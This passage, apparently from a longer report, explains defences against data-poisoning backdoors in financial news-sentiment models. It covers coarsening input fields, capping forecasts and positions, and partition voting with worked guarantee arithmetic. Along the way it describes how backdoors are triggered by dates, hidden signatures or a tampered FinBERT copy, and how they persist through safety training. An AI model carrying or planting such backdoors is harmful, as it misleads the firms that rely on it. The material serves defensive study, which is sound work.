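The proofs therefore do not show that poisoned data alone can plant an undetectable backdoor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that it cannot. Any hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned examples must be learnable, so a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. A signature check is too hard to learn from examples, so poisoned data could not plant one. Even if this argument is right, it does not provide a practical scanner.

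### Giving the model less to react to

A firm can reduce the risk from a backdoor without finding it, for example by training the model further. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while training it to behave well, made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that ordinary safety training is less dependable.

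A simpler option is to remove fields the model does not need, such as the author's name. If a field is useful, the developer can make it coarser, for example by keeping the hour and day of the week but dropping the year. A backdoor set to activate in 2027 could then not get the year from the date field, although the news text might still reveal it.

Coarser fields also make the direct test more complete. If the developer sorts the 1,000 sources into 20 groups and the 500 authors into 10, only 200 combinations remain, and a tester can try them all, on fourteen headlines each, in less than a minute. Rounding could even disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. For example, rounding trading volumes to the nearest thousand destroys a signature hidden in their last three digits. An attacker who expected rounding could hide the signature elsewhere, and Kalavasis and colleagues say attackers could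 adapt to the defences their paper considers.

Removing source names discards information that may make a model more accurate, as web addresses did for Gao and colleagues. A trading firm would have to measure the loss in accuracy on its own data.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong score

A firm can also limit how much any one model affects a trade. In the earlier example, a false forecast of a 5% fall in Harbour Foods brought the combined signal to −0.023 and made the system sell short. If the firm limits the forecast to a change of 2% in either direction, the signal becomes

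0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 0.086 ≈ 0.001

and the system does nothing. The price model can now contribute at most 0.016, which is below the trading threshold of 0.02. With the same limit on the sentiment part, neither model could cause a trade by itself. The disadvantage is that a correct forecast of a 5% fall would no longer cause a trade either, unless the news agreed with it. A backdoor could also still tip the balance when the other model already leaned the same way.

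Position limits cap the loss if a false signal leads to a trade. Suppose a fund has $10 million and may put no more than 2% of it, or $200,000, into one share. If a backdoor makes it buy $200,000 of a share that then falls by 10%, it loses $20,000. But a date trigger could affect every share at once. If the fund made the same trade in ten shares and each fell by 10%, it would lose $200,000, so it also needs a limit on its total exposure. Both limits also reduce the profit from correct signals.

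The firm can require confirmation from an independent source before making large trades. Two websites that reprint the same press release are not independent, nor are two models trained on the same poisoned archive. Waiting for confirmation would have helped with the false Associated Press tweet, but it also delays trades on true news, and prices may move before a second report arrives.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

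Position limits and confirmation work whatever caused the wrong score. Partition voting protects specifically against poisoned training records, with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part based on its contents, so adding one record changes only one part and can change at most one vote.

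Suppose 100 models vote on a headline, with 80 for "negative" and 20 for "positive". Each vote that an attacker changes takes one from the first group and adds one to the second:

| Votes changed | Negative | Positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | Negative |
| 29 | 51 | 49 | Negative |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | Tie |

As *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) sets out, a fixed rule settles ties. If that rule favours "positive", 30 inserted records could change the result, so the guarantee covers

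(80 − 20 − 1) / 2 = 29.5, rounded down to 29 records

Editing an existing record counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two parts. The guarantee therefore covers only 14 edited records.

The guarantee also applies to backdoors, but only if the trigger does not work on models trained without poison, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). A hidden phrase about layoffs fails this condition because it would mislead most of the 100 models even if all their training data were clean. Voting also does not protect against a backdoor in a model that all 100 are built from. If the firm fine-tunes them all from one tampered copy of FinBERT, they may all contain the same hidden rule.

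On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the results for at least half of the test images even with more than 500 images inserted into the training data. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of objects and animals, the same guarantee held against only nine inserted images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each part of the data to train several models.

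#### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. The naive Bayes example shows why dividing the data weakens useful evidence as well as poison. With all 10,000 clean headlines in one model, 50 poisoned records gave the tag a weight of 3.9 towards "negative". If the data were divided among 100 models, those records would reach about 40 of them, usually one record each. The guarantee does not cover this many, but one poisoned record among about 100 clean ones gives the tag a weight of only 0.7. A headline that started at +3 would stay positive in nearly every model.

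Suppose that the word "delisting" appears in 50 of the clean headlines, all correctly labelled negative. A single model trained on all the data would give the word a weight of 3.9 towards "negative". If the other words in a new headline added up to +1, this model would still correctly classify the headline as negative. In the divided system, about 60 of the models would have no training headlines containing the word, and about 30 would have only one. The vote would be roughly 91 to 9 for the wrong answer, "positive". By the same formula as before, inserting up to 40 records would be guaranteed not to change this result.

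The accuracy lost therefore depends on how much of the task relies on rare words, small companies and unusual events, which are common in financial news. Starting every model from a trusted copy of FinBERT should reduce the loss, because each would already have learned something about "delisting" in its earlier training. Using fewer parts would also help, but with 20 models and the same four-to-one majority, the guarantee would cover only five inserted records instead of 29. Voting is also slower, because 100 models have to score every headline.

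A poisoned supplier could easily insert more than 29 records. A firm could respond by putting all of a supplier's records into the same part, so that one supplier could change at most one vote however many records it sent. The 80-to-20 vote would then withstand 29 dishonest suppliers, as long as they could not pass their records off as another supplier's. But a large newswire's whole archive would train only one of the 100 models, and that model's vote would count no more than the vote of a model trained on a small blog.
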